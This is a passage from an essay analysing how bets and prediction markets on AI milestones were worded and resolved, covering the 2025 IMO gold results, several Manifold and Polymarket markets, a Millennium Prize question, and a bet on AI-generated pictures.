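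The evidence for the two results differed. The Olympiad's own coordinators graded Google's solutions. OpenAI had hired three former medallists to grade its answers, and they had to agree on every score. A commenter on *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* (2025) complained that the company had in effect awarded the medal to itself, and thought stricter judges might have put it just below the cutoff. With a score exactly at the cutoff, one lost point would have been enough. If each of the five proofs had a 95% chance of full marks from a strict jury, the chance of keeping all 35 points would be

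0.95⁵ = 77%

Christiano's conditions had also allowed a company's own grading if it looked defensible, and he didn't want to argue over six points or seven. Google's official grade made the question of self-grading less important, since one success was enough.

The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted by Mowshowitz, raised the broader objection that an exam's result depends heavily on its format. A team leader could give the students several days for each problem, let them work together, submit only the best of six answers, or quietly withdraw the team if it did badly. Tao declined to comment on results from companies that hadn't disclosed their methods before the contest. Mowshowitz accepted the objection but thought it mattered mainly for comparing AIs with each other, because almost any high-school student would still score zero with all that help.

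The results can be checked against each version of the terms:

| Terms | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| IMO Grand Challenge, with open-source release | Not met |
| Christiano's conditions for gold | Met |
| Yudkowsky's "technical capability" by the end of 2025 | Met |
| Christiano's "hardest problem" | Not met |

The dispute over the two deadlines did not affect the gold medal question, because the models met both. If the results had arrived in November, the market's resolution would have depended on whether Yudkowsky claimed a win that Christiano only partly accepted.

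Mowshowitz still thought the outcome wasn't clear-cut, because much of Christiano's doubt had been about the hardest problem. Christiano's rule for identifying that problem selected Problem 6, because it was a combinatorics problem that year, and neither model solved it. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) goes further and argues that the medals were weak evidence of progress. The five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any problem an AI had solved. Problem 3 was also unusually easy. More than 15% of human contestants solved it, the highest share for a problem 3 in ten years.

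This seems right about the 2025 medals as evidence, but it isn't a reason to dispute the resolution. The bet was on gold, and Christiano had estimated that in 10% to 20% of years an AI could get gold by solving only the kinds of problem that suit machines. He had also written in 2022 how he would react to each outcome. A gold would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, but he would move less if the AI couldn't solve the hardest problems. Few question writers include such a statement, though it takes only a paragraph. It allowed the bet to resolve yes on its literal terms while recognizing that some golds would be weaker evidence than others.

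### The same scores on other markets

Another Manifold market, *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO) 2025?*, had settled most of the disputes in advance. It specified one year's problems, allowed formal or ordinary language, applied the human time limit without limiting computing power, and banned internet access. It also required the result to be reported within a month of the contest, which the creator said would give companies time to publish while making it less likely that the solutions had leaked into a model's training data. Google's result counts as a yes under these rules.

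The rules still left unclear whether an AI could submit several answers to the same problem and get credit if one was right. When a trader asked about this, another made the sensible guess that it was fine for formal proofs, because a computer can check a billion of them, but impossible in practice for ordinary ones, because nobody would grade ten answers.

*I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a 2023 bet between its author and Michael Vassar. They adopted the criteria of a Metaculus question without the open-source condition, and named Mowshowitz to decide if they disagreed. The AI had to take the most recent Olympiad, so o3 couldn't qualify with the 2024 problems once the 2025 contest had taken place. This rule doesn't exclude a model that trains on July's solutions and takes the same exam in December, although the author thought it was common sense that this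 wouldn't count.

Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal on it?* (2025) resolved no on 29 July. The models from Google and OpenAI were experimental, and outsiders couldn't use them before the contest. A trader protested that researchers had since got gold-level answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the public could already use. The creator replied that those researchers had given the model hints and sampled many solutions. He argued that people who know the answers can nudge a model towards them, and in the extreme case could paste in the solution and ask the model to repeat it.

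The no resolution seems right, but the criteria only required "credible evidence" that outsiders had run the model and produced the solutions, and had no rule on prompts. The creator admitted that he had really wanted to keep information about the problems away from the model, and that he might have done better to ask whether the AI would produce its solutions on the days of the exam. It would be simpler to require that the prompts be published before the problems. He also acknowledged that his judgement might be wrong by offering to pay yes bettors double if the same prompts got gold or close to it in 2026.

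Polymarket had the largest difference between the headline and the rules. The headline of its 2025 market was about whether "any AI gets a gold medal" by the end of the year, but the rules named two resolution sources, the IMO Grand Challenge and the Artificial Intelligence Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO), a prize for AI mathematicians. The market would resolve yes if either source showed that an AI had "won the challenge/prize". Trading volume was about $1 million, and in the last recorded trades, well after the July results, a yes share cost a tenth of a cent.

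Both sources are about open-source systems, and the two models that reached gold scores were not open source. The market's rules never used the words "open source", but its resolution sources introduced the condition that Yudkowsky had dismissed in 2021 as a foolish obstacle. A trader on Manifold guessed this in advance when somebody asked why real-money markets were at 30% while Manifold was at 70%. The trader's guess was that the real-money bets were on an open-source AI.

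Under a narrower reading, no AI can "get" a medal because only high-school students can enter. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* (2025) calls the AI medals unofficial. The rules would have been clearer if they had required a score at or above the gold cutoff, confirmed by the Olympiad's graders or by credible news reports. If Polymarket wanted a market on the two prizes, it could have named them in the headline.

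| Market | Clause that decided it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold, the bet | Either man acknowledges success | 93% after the first announcement |
| Manifold, public access | Outsiders could use the AI beforehand | Resolved no |
| Polymarket, 2025 | One of two prize bodies shows a win | Yes at 0.1 cents |

A fourth market, Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad by the end of 2025?*, had much looser criteria than these. It listed several school contests and required only that the AI "must win Gold". Its mathematics option resolved yes because nobody involved insisted on an official medal, though somebody probably would have if a million dollars had been at stake.

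Polymarket then used the same rules again. In June 2026, a yes share in its *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026* market cost 82 cents. In July, Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced perfect scores on the 2026 problems. An unofficial copy of the Polymarket page from August shows a price between 15 and 22 cents. Very little money was involved, so the prices may not mean much. But if they are right, the price fell by about 60 cents even though the event in the market's headline had happened more convincingly than ever. Since nobody doubted the event, the August price is almost entirely an estimate of P(yes given event), like the last trade in the North Korean missile contract.

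### A Millennium Prize problem

A question about a mathematical prize can fail in the same way as Polymarket's. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Someone writing the question "Will an AI solve a Millennium Prize problem?" has to choose between at least four events that could count as solving one: somebody publishes a proof, a computer or a group of experts checks it, the institute awards the prize, or mathematicians credit the AI.

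Live Science (2026) reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents had taken 88 hours to solve a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. They proved that the equations can "blow up", producing infinite speeds, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. In November 2026, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that the same can happen with no outside force. Terence Tao (2026) discussed their proof in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*. Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

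| Criterion | Proof with an outside force | Proof without one |
|---|---|---|
| An AI found a proof | Met in September 2026 | Depends on how much human help is allowed |
| A computer can check the proof | Met in September 2026 | Met in November 2026 |
| The Clay Institute awards the prize | 2028 at the earliest | 2028 at the earliest |
| The AI gets the credit | Disputed | Shared at best |

The dates in the third row follow from the institute's rules. A solution has to appear in a recognized publication, and mathematicians must still generally accept it at least two years later. A question that required the award by the end of 2027 would therefore resolve no, even though an AI found a proof more than a year earlier. A forecaster who had read the rules should have given a probability close to zero in 2025, however fast they expected AI to improve. People who saw only the forecast would have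 concluded that forecasters doubted AI's mathematical ability.

Whether the outside force is allowed depends on whether one follows the letter or the spirit of the problem. The institute's official description lists several statements, any of which would settle the problem if proved, and the ones about blow-up allow a smooth outside force, so by the letter OpenAI's proof answers the question. Someone who thinks the problem is about what a fluid does when left alone would accept only the November proof, in which people played a larger part. Adding the phrase "the Navier–Stokes problem as officially stated by the Clay Institute" to the question's requirements would have prevented this argument.

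Credit is harder to write into a criterion. The Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven problems, was also proved with AI in November 2026, and "with AI" can mean anything from checking a calculation to supplying the main idea. "Autonomously" doesn't help much, because somebody always chooses the problem and sets up the agents. A writer could instead list what people may do, such as choosing the problem, supplying published papers and restarting the system, and rule out suggesting a strategy. In the Buckmaster dispute, the resolver would still have to find out what OpenAI knew and when. Separate questions about the proof and the credit are probably better, so that a dispute over the credit doesn't delay both.

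The AI Impacts survey avoided nearly all of this by asking when AI would be *able* to solve such a problem, which doesn't require a prize, a publication or a decision on credit.

### A win claimed three years early

The blogger Scott Alexander made a different kind of mistake with a bet on AI-generated pictures. In June 2022 he bet a reader that by June 2025 AI would be able to put the right objects in the right places in a picture. They agreed on five prompts, such as a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder that holds a key in its mouth. The best available model would produce ten pictures for each prompt, and Alexander would win if at least one of the ten was right in every detail for at least three of the prompts.

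Three months later, Alexander claimed victory in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* (2022). He had used pictures from Imagen, a Google model that wouldn't draw people, so the prompts used robots instead of humans. Readers objected, and he withdrew the claim. He won in 2025 with a newer model, as he explained in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025).

The 2022 claim failed under the bet's literal terms because it used different prompts. It still came close to meeting the bet's intent, since drawing a robot with a raven on its shoulder tests nearly the same ability as drawing a woman with one. But "right in every detail" was also open to argument, and the person judging the details stood to win the bet. The terms should have stated whether anyone could change the prompts, and the person judging the pictures should not have known which side each answer favored.

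Alexander could settle the dispute mostly because the deadline left time to wait for a better model, and nothing was lost but time. When a question asks whether something will happen *by* a date, a resolver who sees a doubtful yes can often wait, because a real ability will usually become clearer later. Resolvers can't do this after the deadline has passed, or when the question is about one particular exam. Waiting can also give the wrong answer to a question about *when* an AI first did something, since the doubtful case may have been the first.

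Alexander at least had definite prompts to return to. The Manifold market on weak AGI by the end of 2025 depended on whether unnamed "industry experts" agreed, so waiting would only have added more expert opinions. The Olympiad market named two people whom traders could question, and one of them eventually gave a written answer.

### What the disputes leave out

These cases are not a fair sample of AI questions, because they were included for having been disputed in public, and questions that resolve without trouble leave little to read. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, Alexander collects disputed markets from Polymarket and Kalshi, and notes that Polymarket settles about a thousand markets a month and Kalshi closer to five thousand. At the 0.31% rate of formal disputes that Mahrous found on Polymarket, a thousand markets would produce about three disputes.

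He thinks all but one of the main disputes were honest disagreements over ambiguous rules. In the exception, traders who wanted a market on a mineral deal between the US and Ukraine to resolve yes pushed for a new vote when Polymarket's staff were out of the office. A staff member objected two minutes before the vote closed, too late for the voters to change their minds.

Some of his other cases could easily have parallels in AI. Kalshi settled a market on the audience for the Oscars using the first figure that the New York Times published, and didn't change the result when the newspaper published a higher figure the next day. A leaderboard of AI models could likewise correct a score after a question has been settled. Polymarket relied on a research institute's map to decide whether Russia had captured a Ukrainian town. The map briefly showed a capture that hadn't happened, the market resolved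 yes, and the institute later called the change unauthorized. A question that depends on one company's benchmark page could be manipulated in the same way.

A list of disputes also misses questions that misled people without causing a dispute. If every trader reads the rules, as they seem to have done in Polymarket's Olympiad market, the price can settle near zero with little argument. Nobody has a reason to protest, and the only people misled are readers who saw just the headline and the price.

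To find out which wording works, someone would also have to count the AI questions that nobody disputed, because counting only the disputes can mislead. Suppose 10 of 1,000 markets that name a published source end in a dispute, and 5 of 100 markets that name a person as judge do. The markets with a published source would account for two-thirds of the disputes, but those with a personal judge would be five times as likely to end in one (5% against 1%).
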